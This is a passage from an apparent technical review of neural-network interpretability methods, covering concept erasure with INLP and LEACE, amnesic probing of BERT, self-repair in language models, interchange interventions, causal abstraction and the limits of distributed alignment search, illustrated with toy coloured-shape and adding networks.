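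LEACE therefore guarantees both linear erasure and a minimal change for the data distribution used to compute the formula. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that this guarantee covers the data as a whole but does not extend to each class of a task separately. Ravfogel and colleagues had described the same gap for INLP, where gender might be unpredictable across all professions but still predictable among nurses.

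The nine coloured shapes show what linear erasure can miss. Suppose we use LEACE to erase colour from both codes, with all nine objects equally common. In the factored code, the three colour coordinates become 1/3 for every object and the shape coordinates stay as they were. No reader of any kind can now recover the colour. In the table code, the red circle becomes

7/9, −2/9, −2/9, 1/9, 1/9, 1/9, 1/9, 1/9, 1/9.

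The averages for red, green and blue objects are now equal, so a linear probe trained with cross-entropy can do no better than assign each colour a probability of one third. But the first coordinate is still the largest, and the later layers use the largest coordinate to determine the answer, so the network still answers "red". It also gets the other eight objects right. The lesion doesn't affect the network's perfect accuracy on colour questions because the table code has no separate representation of colour.

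Most lesion tests have used linear erasers, but non-linear ones also exist. *Shielded Representations* (2023) describes one that follows the gradients of a small neural network instead of the directions of a linear probe.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues applied INLP to BERT's final layer and measured how well the model could then predict words. They studied six properties: the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, fine and coarse part-of-speech tags, named entities (whether a word belongs to the name of a person, place or the like), and the starts and ends of phrases.

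Any damage to a representation may hurt performance, so the experiment included two controls. The first removed the same number of directions at random. The second gave the network the correct value of the erased property as an extra input and retrained only the final prediction step. If performance then recovers, the missing property can account for the original drop.

In the main experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any removal was about 94 per cent.

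| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal (%) | Word accuracy, property removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
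| Phrase start | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Phrase end | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Probe accuracy did not match how much the task depended on a property. A probe detected phrase starts 26 points more accurately than always guessing the most common label, yet erasing them slightly improved word prediction. For named entities, the probe's advantage was only 7 points, but erasing them lowered word prediction accuracy by 11 points. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was about 0.09 in magnitude (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase starts show that a property can be easy to decode from a layer and unnecessary there.

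The effects also had a plausible pattern. Knowing the target word's part of speech should help more with conjunctions than with nouns, because there are few conjunctions and thousands of nouns. When BERT could not see the target word, erasing coarse part-of-speech tags cut its accuracy on conjunctions from 78 to 4 per cent, but on nouns only from 43 to 34. Its predictions changed from words such as "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final".

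The result for grammatical relations is much weaker. INLP removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors. Removing that many random directions was enough to reduce accuracy to 12.3 per cent, and supplying the correct relations restored it only to 73.8 per cent. Elazar and colleagues conclude that INLP had removed other features along with grammatical relations.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties with more precise erasers. This time, INLP failed the random-direction control for two of the three properties.

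| Property | INLP (%) | Random, same number as INLP (%) | LEACE (%) | Random, same number as LEACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

The percentages are BERT's accuracy at predicting words. INLP needed more rounds than in the original study, which Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute to random factors such as the starting weights of the probes. By the end, it had removed almost all of the representation. LEACE and mean projection both passed the control for all three properties. Mean projection, a simpler method from *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022), removes the differences between group averages in a single projection.

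The rerun supports the original claim that BERT's word predictions depend on parts of speech, but it finds a much smaller effect. Erasing fine part-of-speech tags lowered BERT's score by 82 points with INLP in 2020 and by 23 with LEACE. The order of importance also changed, since grammatical relations had seemed the most important of the three, but erasing them with LEACE lowered the score by only 7 points. These figures come from single runs on one model, so small differences are unreliable, but INLP itself evidently caused most of the original drop.

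### Erasing the wrong feature

A more precise eraser still depends on labels, and labels for one property often carry information about another. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that this can make INLP fail even under ideal conditions. They assume that a representation keeps the features of the concept separate from the features of the main task, and that the concept's features alone allow perfect linear classification. The probe therefore doesn't need the task features, but they prove that it will use them anyway if the task features also predict the concept among the examples closest to the boundary. This happens because standard training favours the boundary with the widest margin, and tilting the boundary towards the task features widens the margin.

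A made-up case with four people meets the conditions of the proof. Each person has a profession feature and a gender feature, and a classifier predicts profession from the sign of the profession feature alone.

| Person | Gender | Profession and gender features | After one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0, 0 |
| B | 2 | −0.6, −0.8 | 0, 0 |
| C | 1 | 1, 2 | −0.32, 0.24 |
| D | 2 | 1, −2 | 1.6, −1.2 |

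The gender feature separates the genders perfectly, with a margin of 0.8. But the direction (0.6, 0.8), which mixes in profession, gives a margin of 1, so a maximum-margin probe learns that direction instead. Projecting it out reduces A and B to zero. It also gives C and D opposite signs on the profession feature, although they have the same profession and had the same value before. The classifier, which used to ignore gender, now separates C from D by gender. Its accuracy has fallen, and someone running a lesion test would take the fall as evidence that the classifier had been using gender all along.

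Further rounds cannot repair this. Kumar and colleagues prove that the first projection mixes the features irreversibly and that later projections generally keep shrinking the representation, until nothing may be left. In the example, the second round reduces the representations of all four people to zero.

They report the same failures in experiments on natural language inference, sentiment analysis, detecting mentions in tweets, and a synthetic task. The more strongly the concept correlated with the task, the more task information INLP removed, until the classifier was guessing at random. When they started from a classifier that did not use the concept, INLP either made it use the concept or lowered its accuracy. In their tests, adversarial removal, which trains the network against a probe, often left about as much of the concept in the representation as ordinary training did.

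LEACE avoids the long series of projections but not the problem of correlation. Its guarantee requires every feature to have the same average for both genders. The profession feature in the example averages 0.8 for gender 1 and 0.2 for gender 2, so LEACE has to change it too. Elazar and colleagues' control with the correct labels only partly helps because, as they acknowledge, a network may use the labels to make up for the loss of something else.

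### Completeness and intervention selectivity

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of failure. Completeness is how fully an intervention changes the targeted property, and intervention selectivity is how far it leaves other properties alone. Intervention selectivity is unrelated to the control-task selectivity of a probe. They measured both completeness and intervention selectivity with validation probes, which they trained on different data from the probes that guide the intervention. They also removed the correlation between the two properties they studied from the validation probes' training data.

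Let P̂ be the probabilities that a validation probe gives to the values of the targeted property after the intervention, and let P* be the ideal ones. The distance δ between them is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Some interventions aim to replace one value with another, for example singular with plural. Canby and colleagues call these counterfactual interventions. Here P* gives the new value a probability of 1, and

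completeness = 1 − δ(P̂, P*).

For removal, P* gives each of the k possible values the same probability, and

completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) δ(P̂, P*).

If a validation probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.9 after an attempt to erase number, δ is 0.4 and completeness is 0.2. For a property j that should not change, with probabilities Pⱼ before the intervention and P̂ⱼ after it,

intervention selectivity = 1 − δ(P̂ⱼ, Pⱼ) / m,

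where m = max(1 − min Pⱼ, max Pⱼ) is the largest distance possible. Doing nothing at all would score a perfect 1 on intervention selectivity, so Canby and colleagues combine the two scores in their harmonic mean, which they call reliability. It is low whenever either score is low.

They tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb must agree with "boy" and not with "keys". The target was the number of the subject, and the property to leave alone was the number of the noun just before the blank. These are the final-layer scores at each method's most reliable setting:

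| Method | Type | Completeness | Intervention selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear, counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | non-linear, counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | non-linear, counterfactual | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | non-linear, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | linear, removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | linear, removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

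RLACE searches for the smallest subspace whose removal prevents a linear probe from predicting the property. The three non-linear methods adjust the representation along a probe's gradients until the probe predicts the property's other value. These methods were the most reliable in the first nine layers, and AlterRep was the most reliable in the last three. The removal methods were the least reliable in nearly every layer.

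The comparison between INLP and AlterRep is the most informative because both used the same probes, so probe quality cannot explain the gap in completeness. INLP deletes the probes' directions, while AlterRep pushes the representation across their boundaries. Canby and colleagues suggest that the problem is removal itself. One can replace "boy" with "boys", but no English sentence has a subject with no number, so an erased representation corresponds to no possible input.

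The validation probes never saw erased vectors in training, so their confident answers on such vectors may be errors rather than signs that BERT can still find the grammatical number. BERT's later layers never saw such vectors in training either, so a change in its output may also be a reaction to unfamiliar input. The study covers one model and two properties with two values each, and it does not include LEACE. In this study, the more reliable interventions also had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb. AlterRep reduced BERT's accuracy from 98.6 per cent to nearly zero at most settings.

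### Backups and self-repair

A clean lesion can leave the output unchanged because another part of the network compensates. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced one layer's output with its output for a different prompt. They then compared the resulting fall in the score of the model's preferred word with the layer's direct contribution to that score. Without compensation, the fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, since the replacement may also disrupt later layers, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

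Two mechanisms compensated for the lesion. In some cases a later attention layer, which moves information between words, contributed more than it had before. Other late layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred word, lowered it less. When the lesion was in the middle of the network, the two mechanisms together restored about 70 per cent of the loss. Earlier researchers had suspected that such backups came from dropout, which trains a network to work with units missing, but this model was trained without it.

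McGrath and colleagues give a toy example of the effect. A unit x copies the input u, and a later unit outputs 0 if x = u and u otherwise. The network's output is the sum of the two units. In the intact network, x produces the whole answer, but setting x to 0 still leaves the output at u.

Lesion tests can also miss duplicate modules. Suppose two modules both compute an object's colour and the output takes the stronger signal. Removing either module changes nothing, so testing one at a time would suggest that both are unnecessary, but removing both destroys the answer. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, built a synthetic network with such redundant pairs and trained a second model to predict the effects of removals. Raising the number of joint interventions on pairs from 4 to 56 cut the model's error on untested interventions from 0.0335 to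 0.0148. However, testing pairs soon takes a lot of compute, because a thousand components form almost half a million pairs.

McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, so their results don't show whether single features also have backups. Elazar and colleagues' results suggest that erased properties can at least become readable again. When they erased coarse part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the target word visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Later layers may have recomputed the tags from other words in the sentence, or converted non-linear information that INLP had left behind back into linear form.

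### What a removal result licenses

If performance falls much further than it does after random removal, the output depends on something in the erased directions. Researchers can attribute the fall to the property itself only if validation probes find that correlated properties have survived and supplying the correct labels restores most of the performance. Even then, the size of the fall depends as much on the eraser as on the network, as the drop from 82 points to 23 shows. Dependence on a property also does not establish that the network stores it in structured form, since the erased directions may mix colour with shape.

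If performance does not fall, we can conclude that the network, otherwise intact, does not need what the eraser removed from that layer for that task. After linear erasure, the network may still read the property non-linearly, as in the table code, or from a backup elsewhere. It may also have finished using the property before that layer. Erasing phrase boundaries from BERT's final layer made no difference, but when Elazar and colleagues hid the target word and erased the boundaries from earlier layers, word prediction suffered most from erasures around layers 5 to 7. A null result is stronger evidence if the property is erased at every layer. Belrose and colleagues do this by applying LEACE at each layer in turn, which they call concept scrubbing, though each additional erasure may also remove more of the features that correlate with the property.

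## Swapping internal states between inputs

When researchers erase colour from a representation, the later layers receive an object with no colour, which no real input could produce. Researchers can instead replace the colour with one taken from the network's processing of another input. If the network stores colour separately, replacing the colour part of a red circle's representation with that of a blue square should make the network give the answer for a blue circle. This is a more specific prediction than in a lesion test, where researchers predict only that performance will fall.

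### The procedure

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, called this kind of swap an interchange intervention. It needs two inputs, the base and the source, and a causal model, which is a small program or graph of variables proposed to describe how the network computes its answer. For a network that adds three digits i, j and k, one causal model computes S = i + j and then returns S + k. The researcher guesses which part of the network, L, corresponds to S, and tests the guess in four steps.

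1. Run the network on the source and store the state of L.
2. Run the network on the base, but replace the state of L with the stored one before the later layers use it.
3. Make the same change in the causal model by computing S for the source and using it in the calculation for the base.
4. Compare the two outputs.

With 1, 2, 3 as the base and 4, 5, 6 as the source, the causal model returns 9 + 3 = 12. The first unit of the adding network described earlier fails this test because the network's output copies the middle unit, so it still returns 6 after the swap. If we change the output weights from 0, 1, 0 to 1, 0, 1, the network instead adds its first unit, i + j, and its third, k. The two networks return the same sum for every input, and probing gives the same results for both because their hidden layers are identical. Swapping the first unit distinguishes them, since the new network then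 returns 12.

Many researchers call the replacement step activation patching. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use this name for replacing any portion of an intermediate layer's activity, whether the whole layer, a single neuron or a subspace, with activity from another run. McGrath and colleagues did this when they replaced a layer's output with its output for a different prompt. Some patching experiments measure only how much the network's output changes, while an interchange intervention also requires that output to match the causal model's.

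Causal mediation analysis divides the effect of changing an input into an indirect effect, which passes through a chosen internal state, and a direct effect, which does not. In the new adding network, changing the input from 1, 2, 3 to 4, 5, 6 raises the output by 9. Changing only the first unit to its new value raises the output by 6, which is the indirect effect. Changing the input while holding that unit at its old value raises the output by 3, which is the direct effect. A Stanford AI Lab article treats mediation analysis as a special case of the approach described here, in which the causal model is a chain of three variables. Vig and colleagues (2020) used mediation analysis to study gender bias and, according to Geiger and colleagues, found that a few neurons mediated the bias.

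### Causal abstraction and interchange intervention accuracy

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and an equation for each variable that gives its value in terms of the others. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value. An alignment matches each variable with its own part of the network, such as a group of neurons or a subspace. Some parts of the network may not match any variable.

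The causal model is a causal abstraction of the network, under a given alignment, when aligned interventions on the two always have the same effect. Let C^(V←s)(b) be the causal model's output for base b when variable V takes the value it has for source s. Let N^(L←s)(b) be the network's output for b when part L takes its state from s. If L plays the role of V, then for every b and s

N^(L←s)(b) = C^(V←s)(b).

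Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tested pairs for which this holds:

accuracy = (number of pairs (b, s) with N^(L←s)(b) = C^(V←s)(b)) / (number of pairs tested).

If we align S with the first hidden unit, the network that adds its first and third units scores 100 per cent. The network that copies its middle unit scores 6.7 per cent over all possible digits. It succeeds only on pairs where i + j is the same for base and source, so the swap changes nothing.

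A causal abstraction can be much simpler than the network. Geiger and colleagues point out that the part of the network aligned with S may receive input from k, and even correlate with k, although the causal model has no arrow from k to S. The abstraction holds as long as later computation does not use this information about k.

### Swapping colours in the two codes

The causal model for the nine coloured shapes has one variable for colour and one for shape, and its output includes both. When we swap colour, the correct output has the source's colour and the base's shape. There are 9 × 9 = 81 ordered pairs of base and source, including each object paired with itself.

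In the factored code, we replace the three colour coordinates of one input with those of another. Replacing the colour coordinates of a red circle (1 0 0, 1 0 0) with those of a blue square (0 0 1, 0 1 0) gives (0 0 1, 1 0 0). This is the vector for a blue circle, so the network answers correctly. The same happens for all 81 pairs.

The table code has no coordinates reserved for colour, but it does have the three directions that the linear probe used, each of which adds up one colour's coordinates. To swap colour, we remove the base's projection onto these directions and add the source's. The red circle's projection is 1/3 in each of the three red coordinates, and the blue square's is 1/3 in each of the three blue ones. With the red circle as base and the blue square as source, the result is

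2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3.

The red circle's coordinate is still the largest, so the network answers "red circle" when the correct answer is "blue circle". It makes the same kind of mistake on all 54 pairs whose colours differ. For the other 27 pairs, the swap leaves the vector unchanged and the answer is right. Interchange intervention accuracy is therefore 27/81, or 33 per cent, the same as the network would score without any swap. On the 54 pairs where the answer should change, the table code scores 0 per cent and the factored code scores 100 per cent.

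Moving the vector farther does not help. At twice the distance, the red circle's coordinate falls to 1/3 and all three blue coordinates rise to 2/3, so the blue circle, square and triangle tie for the largest.

The linear probe for colour scored perfectly on both codes because it used its own method to decode them. In a swap, the network's later layers decode the state, so the researcher does not have to assume how they do so. The swap also tests more than colour, because the shape must stay the same when the colour changes.

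The result therefore depends on both the code and the later layers. Suppose we keep the table code but replace the later layers with ones that add up the coordinates for each colour and, separately, for each shape. After the swap above, the colour totals are 0 for red, 0 for green and 1 for blue, and the shape totals are 1 for circle and 0 for the others. This network outputs "blue circle", and its output is correct for all 81 pairs. Its later layers use the same vectors as if colour and shape were separate variables. By the definition given earlier, this network has structured form and the original table network does not.

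A complete test would also swap shape, and combine the colour from one source with the shape from another. Swapping the entire vector would be uninformative because the network would give the source's answer whichever code it used.

### Two studies of BERT

The first interchange interventions on a trained language network used natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Geiger and colleagues built 2,678 examples in which the two sentences differ by one word, and one of those words is more general than the other. "Dance" implies "move", but "not move" implies "not dance", so negation reverses the answer. Their causal model has one intermediate variable, the relation between the two words. The model returns that relation, or its reverse if the sentences contain "not".

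BERT at first correctly answered 94.4 per cent of the examples without negation but only 2.2 per cent of those with it. After further training on some negated examples, it correctly answered 90.0 per cent of negated examples that used different words. To find where BERT stored the relation between the words, Geiger and colleagues considered 36 vectors, one for each of three positions in the text at each of its 12 layers. Linear probes could read the relation from 34 of them. Preliminary random swaps suggested that the third-layer vector for the changed word in the second sentence was the most promising. They then swapped this vector between every pair of examples, which took about 7 million interventions.

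The largest groups of examples found to match the causal model on every swap had 98, 63, 47 and 37 members. If the swaps had affected the output at random, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would have been below 10⁻⁸, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But even the largest group was less than 4 per cent of the data. It included only 13 of the 69 more specific words in the dataset, so the causal model described BERT's handling of a limited vocabulary.

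In 2021, Geiger and colleagues studied harder sentence pairs, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The full causal model compares matching words, then matching phrases, then whole sentences. They tested one intermediate relation at a time. For each candidate location, they took 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly and ran swaps for all one million ordered pairs. They linked two examples if the swap succeeded in both directions, then looked for the largest group in which every example was linked to every other. The group had to include at least one swap that should change the answer. Our original table code scores zero by this measure, because its successful pairs form three groups of one colour each, and no swap within a group should change the answer.

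| Relation tested | BERT, largest group (% of examples) | LSTM, largest group (% of examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Object noun phrase | 38.3 | 0.7 |
| Negation | 21.4 | 0.7 |
| Object adjective | 14.1 | 0.9 |
| Verb phrase | 11.4 | 0.4 |
| Object quantifier ("every", "no") | 7.3 | 0.9 |
| Subject noun | 5.5 | 1.2 |

The LSTM, an older type of network, scored 46.3 per cent on the task itself, against BERT's 88.5. BERT's best result came from the fourth-layer vector for the adjective in the first sentence's object. Probes could read the object relation from nearly every location, but swaps worked at only a few.

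Geiger and colleagues also tested alternative variables by adding words to the object phrase or removing words from it. None produced a larger group, but a variable that also included the first sentence's subject noun reached 37.2 per cent. The evidence for exactly which words the variable covers is therefore weaker than the evidence that BERT computes something like it.

BERT learned this structure from training data that, as Geiger and colleagues explain, included labels for the relation between each pair of matching phrases as well as for the full sentences. Without the phrase labels, its accuracy on the task fell to 54.5 per cent. The study shows that a network can acquire part of a causal model's structure when its training data include labels for the intermediate steps, but it does not establish how often this happens without them.

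Both studies swapped whole vectors at one position in the text. The successful swaps are evidence about where BERT stores a relation and how it uses that relation, but they cannot show that the relation has its own subspace within the vector. Later researchers have swapped subspaces, often ones they found by training.

### Swapped states that never occur naturally

A swap combines parts of two internal states, and the network may never produce that combination on its own. If it responds unusually, the result may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Grant and colleagues give a geometric example. Suppose the natural vectors for some class fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, about 1.41 from its centre.

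They prove that swapping coordinates always produces another natural vector only if the set of natural vectors contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. The same reasoning applies to blocks of coordinates. The factored code contains every colour with every shape, so swapping its colour block always produces a vector that the network already uses for some object. The table code lacks this property in its colour directions, and the swap above produced a vector with negative entries, which no object's vector has.

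Grant and colleagues also measured the problem in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using three common interventions: adding the average difference between two groups of inputs, rebuilding a vector from a set of learned features, and swapping a learned subspace. All three moved vectors further from the natural distribution than natural samples were from one another. Some published experiments use much stronger interventions, multiplying a feature's value by as much as 15.

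Such a departure can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and the departure v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the layer's output does not change. This happens in the table code when later layers add up coordinates by colour and by shape. The swapped vector is unnatural, but it gives the same totals as the natural vector for a blue circle. If later layers instead select the largest coordinate, the same vector leads to the wrong result.

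In other cases the departure can produce false support for a hypothesis. Grant and colleagues describe a network that computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and answers according to the sign of y. For natural inputs h₁ and h₂ are always equal, so they cancel and the other two coordinates determine the answer. The base (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1 and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. If we replace only the base's second coordinate, we get (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1. The answer changes to the source's, as if the second coordinate stored the class. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical networks. In another of their examples, an intervention gives the expected answer by activating a hidden unit that stays at zero for every natural input.

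An intervention can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In a third example, the patched network gives the expected answer until a separate context value passes 0.75, then switches to an unrelated class. Without the patch, it switches only when the value reaches 1. Tests that used only context values below 0.75 would miss this difference.

Grant and colleagues' main remedy applies when researchers train the choice of subspace. It adds a loss, the counterfactual latent loss, that keeps the swapped vector ĥ close to a target h*. The target is the average of natural vectors that already have the values the swap should produce, so for a red circle given the colour blue it is the vector for a blue circle. The loss is

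½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Training changes only the subspace and leaves the network's weights alone.

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this loss brought swapped vectors closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. Grant and colleagues compared the loss with the usual training on outputs in a synthetic task with ten classes. The distance between the swapped and natural distributions was 0.032 with the usual training and 0.007 with the new loss, and accuracy was above 99 per cent with both. The new loss helped more when they found a subspace using one set of classes and tested it on another. Subspaces that had moved vectors further from the natural distribution in training had lower accuracy on the new classes, and this relationship accounted for 73 per cent of the variation.

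This remedy reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Grant and colleagues say that a small departure can still activate a hidden pathway, and that their loss penalises harmless departures as well as harmful ones. They also recommend reporting how far an intervention moves representations and repeating it in different contexts. Another option is to project the altered vector back onto the natural ones. In the table code this would undo the swap, because the nearest natural vector is the original red circle.

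### Partial agreement and untested pairs

An interchange intervention accuracy below 100 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing what the network would score if the swaps had no effect. That baseline was 33 per cent for the nine objects and 6.7 per cent for the adding network. In the 2020 BERT dataset, every pair of sentences appears in both orders, so the two relations are equally common and half of all swaps replace a relation with the same one. A network that answered the original inputs correctly would therefore score 50 per cent even if the swaps had no effect. Accuracy on swaps that should change the answer is more informative than accuracy on all swaps.

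The same accuracy can also reflect different patterns of success. Suppose 1,000 examples fall into ten groups of 100, and swaps succeed between groups but fail between different examples in the same group. Accuracy would be about 90 per cent, yet the largest set in which every swap works would contain only ten examples, one from each group. Conversely, BERT's fully consistent set of 383 examples accounts for only about 15 per cent of the million pairs. Accuracy measures how often the causal model correctly predicts the result of a swap, while the size of the largest consistent set measures how many inputs the model describes without exception.

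Failed swaps do not show that the network lacks the variable. Geiger and colleagues note that BERT might store the relation in different locations for different inputs, or in individual units, which swapping the whole vector cannot isolate.

Success on a sample of input pairs does not prove that the causal model is a causal abstraction either. Geiger and colleagues prove that the relation holds for a set of inputs if every ordered pair in the set succeeds. Testing all 81 pairs of coloured shapes is easy, but the 2021 dataset had 570,000 examples, which make about 325 billion ordered pairs. If 1,000 randomly chosen pairs all succeeded, a failure rate of 0.3 per cent would still be compatible with the result at the 95 per cent confidence level. That would be almost a billion failures, which might all involve one rare kind of sentence.

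Searching for a location is another reason for caution, because the more locations researchers try, the more likely it is that one will fit the tested pairs by luck. Geiger and colleagues tried dozens of locations for each relation in the 2021 study and reported the best. Researchers should check the best location on pairs they didn't use to choose it.

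## How freely the representation may be searched for

Nobody knows in advance where a network stores a variable. Swapping whole vectors, as Geiger and colleagues did with BERT, can narrow the search, but the variable may occupy a subspace that doesn't line up with any neuron. Even a small layer contains infinitely many subspaces, so researchers can't try them all and instead use training to find one. The less they restrict this search, the more likely it is to find something that passes the swap test in a network that does not store the variable separately.

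### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced the standard method, distributed alignment search, in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The researcher first chooses a causal model, a layer of the network, and the number of dimensions, k, for the variable. Training then uses many pairs of inputs.

1. Run the network on the base and the source, and record the layer's vectors, h_b and h_s.
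2. Multiply both vectors by a matrix R that rotates the space. This changes the coordinates but keeps all distances and angles.
3. Replace the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source.
4. Rotate the result back and let the remaining layers compute an output from it.
5. Make the same swap in the causal model, and adjust R by gradient descent so that the network becomes more likely to give the causal model's answer.

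The network's own weights stay fixed. If P is the projection onto the subspace that the k rotated coordinates span, the new vector is

ĥ = h_b + P(h_s − h_b).

If the causal model has several variables, each gets its own block of coordinates and may take its value from a different source. After training, researchers measure interchange intervention accuracy on pairs they did not use to train R.

A probe learns from the variable's value, whereas the rotation R learns from the output that the causal model gives after a swap. A rotation can therefore score well only if the network's later layers respond to the swap, but the loss does not depend on how that response arises.

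Later versions leave fewer choices to the researcher. Sutter and colleagues describe one by Wu and colleagues (2023) that learns the number of dimensions during training, and another by Sun and colleagues (2025) that trains a second network to locate the information.

### A swap that works through a dormant unit

Makelov and colleagues argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) that a swap in a learned subspace can change the output by activating a parallel pathway, without controlling the feature that the researcher meant to change. Three hidden units are enough to show how. Suppose that for an input x they take the values

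x,  0  and  x,

and that the output weights are 0, 2 and 1. The output is x, and the third unit does all the work. The output ignores the first unit. The second unit is dormant, meaning that it is zero for every input, although the output would respond if it changed.

Now suppose the search returns the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2. With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, the hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the component along this direction adds (2, 2, 0) to the base, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the source's answer. The output matches the source's answer for every other pair too, so interchange intervention accuracy is 100 per cent.

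Swapping either of the first two units alone changes nothing. The combined direction works because the first unit supplies information about x and the second passes it to the output. Swapping the third unit, or swapping along any of infinitely many other directions, also scores 100 per cent, so the training loss can't be used to identify the direction that the network actually uses.

Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a subspace rather than from a basic flaw in the method. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argued that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. The second argument fits the example, because moving the vector along the combined direction changes the output and so gives a researcher control over the network. But a claim about how the network stores x concerns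 what the network does without intervention, and on ordinary inputs the second unit contributes nothing.

The remaining risk is practical, and researchers can check for it. The vector (3, 2, 1) never occurs naturally, so the distance measures that Grant and colleagues recommend would flag it. A researcher can also swap only the part of the direction that the output depends on. In the example this is the second unit, which is zero in both base and source, so the swap has no effect. The third unit passes the same check. This check is harder to apply in a deep network, where many non-linear layers follow the swap and no single set of weights determines which part the output depends on.

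### Any algorithm, given a free enough map

A rotation is one kind of alignment map, a function that rewrites a layer's vector in new coordinates before the swap and can be reversed afterwards. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any invertible function is allowed, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task, given these assumptions:

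- The possible inputs can be numbered in a list, as texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some vector that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable of the algorithm its own place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

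The paper proves that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the assumption about distinct activations, if we ignore rounding. It also reports a test in which 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network all produced different hidden states.

The inputs and swaps produce far fewer hidden states than there are real numbers, so the proof can construct a map that gives every state a different number on every coordinate. Each coordinate alone then identifies the state, and with it the value of any variable. Swapping coordinates between two states creates a hybrid, for which the causal model determines the correct answer. Infinitely many vectors lead the network to that answer, and the inverse map sends the hybrid to one that is not already in use. Every swap then gives the right answer because the map in effect runs the algorithm itself.

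The nine coloured shapes are a small example of this. In the original table network, later layers choose the object with the largest coordinate, and swapping colour along the probe's directions failed on every pair whose colours differed. A better rotation might help a little, but no rotation can make all the swaps work. To see why, let a and b be two objects that differ in both colour and shape, such as the red circle and the blue square. Let t be the object with b's colour and a's shape (the blue circle), and let u be the object with a's colour and b's shape (the red square).

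When a is the base, the swap succeeds only if the coordinate for t ends up larger than those for a and b. When b is the base, the coordinate for u must end up larger than both. Adding these four conditions gives

(e_t − e_u) · P(e_b − e_a) > 1,

where e_t is the table vector for t, and so on. But e_t − e_u and e_b − e_a are perpendicular and each has length √2, and for two such vectors the left side can never exceed 1. At most one of the two swaps can therefore succeed. There are 18 such pairs of objects, so at least 18 of the 81 swaps fail, and accuracy cannot exceed 78 per cent.

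A non-linear map has no such limit. Let the map exchange each object's table vector with its factored vector, padded with three zeros, and leave every other vector alone. The red circle becomes

1 0 0, 1 0 0, 0 0 0.

Replacing its colour with the blue square's gives

0 0 1, 1 0 0, 0 0 0,

and the map sends this back to the table vector for the blue circle. The network answers "blue circle", as it should, and all 81 swaps succeed.

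The network has not changed. The separate variables for colour and shape exist only in the map, a list of nine pairs that the researcher supplied. Checking for unnatural vectors would not reveal this, because every swap produces a vector that the network uses for a real object. The same method also works for variables that make no sense. There are 5,040 essentially different ways to arrange nine objects in a three-by-three grid and describe each object by its row and column. Colour and shape give one of these arrangements, and a suitable list gives 100 per cent for each of the others too.

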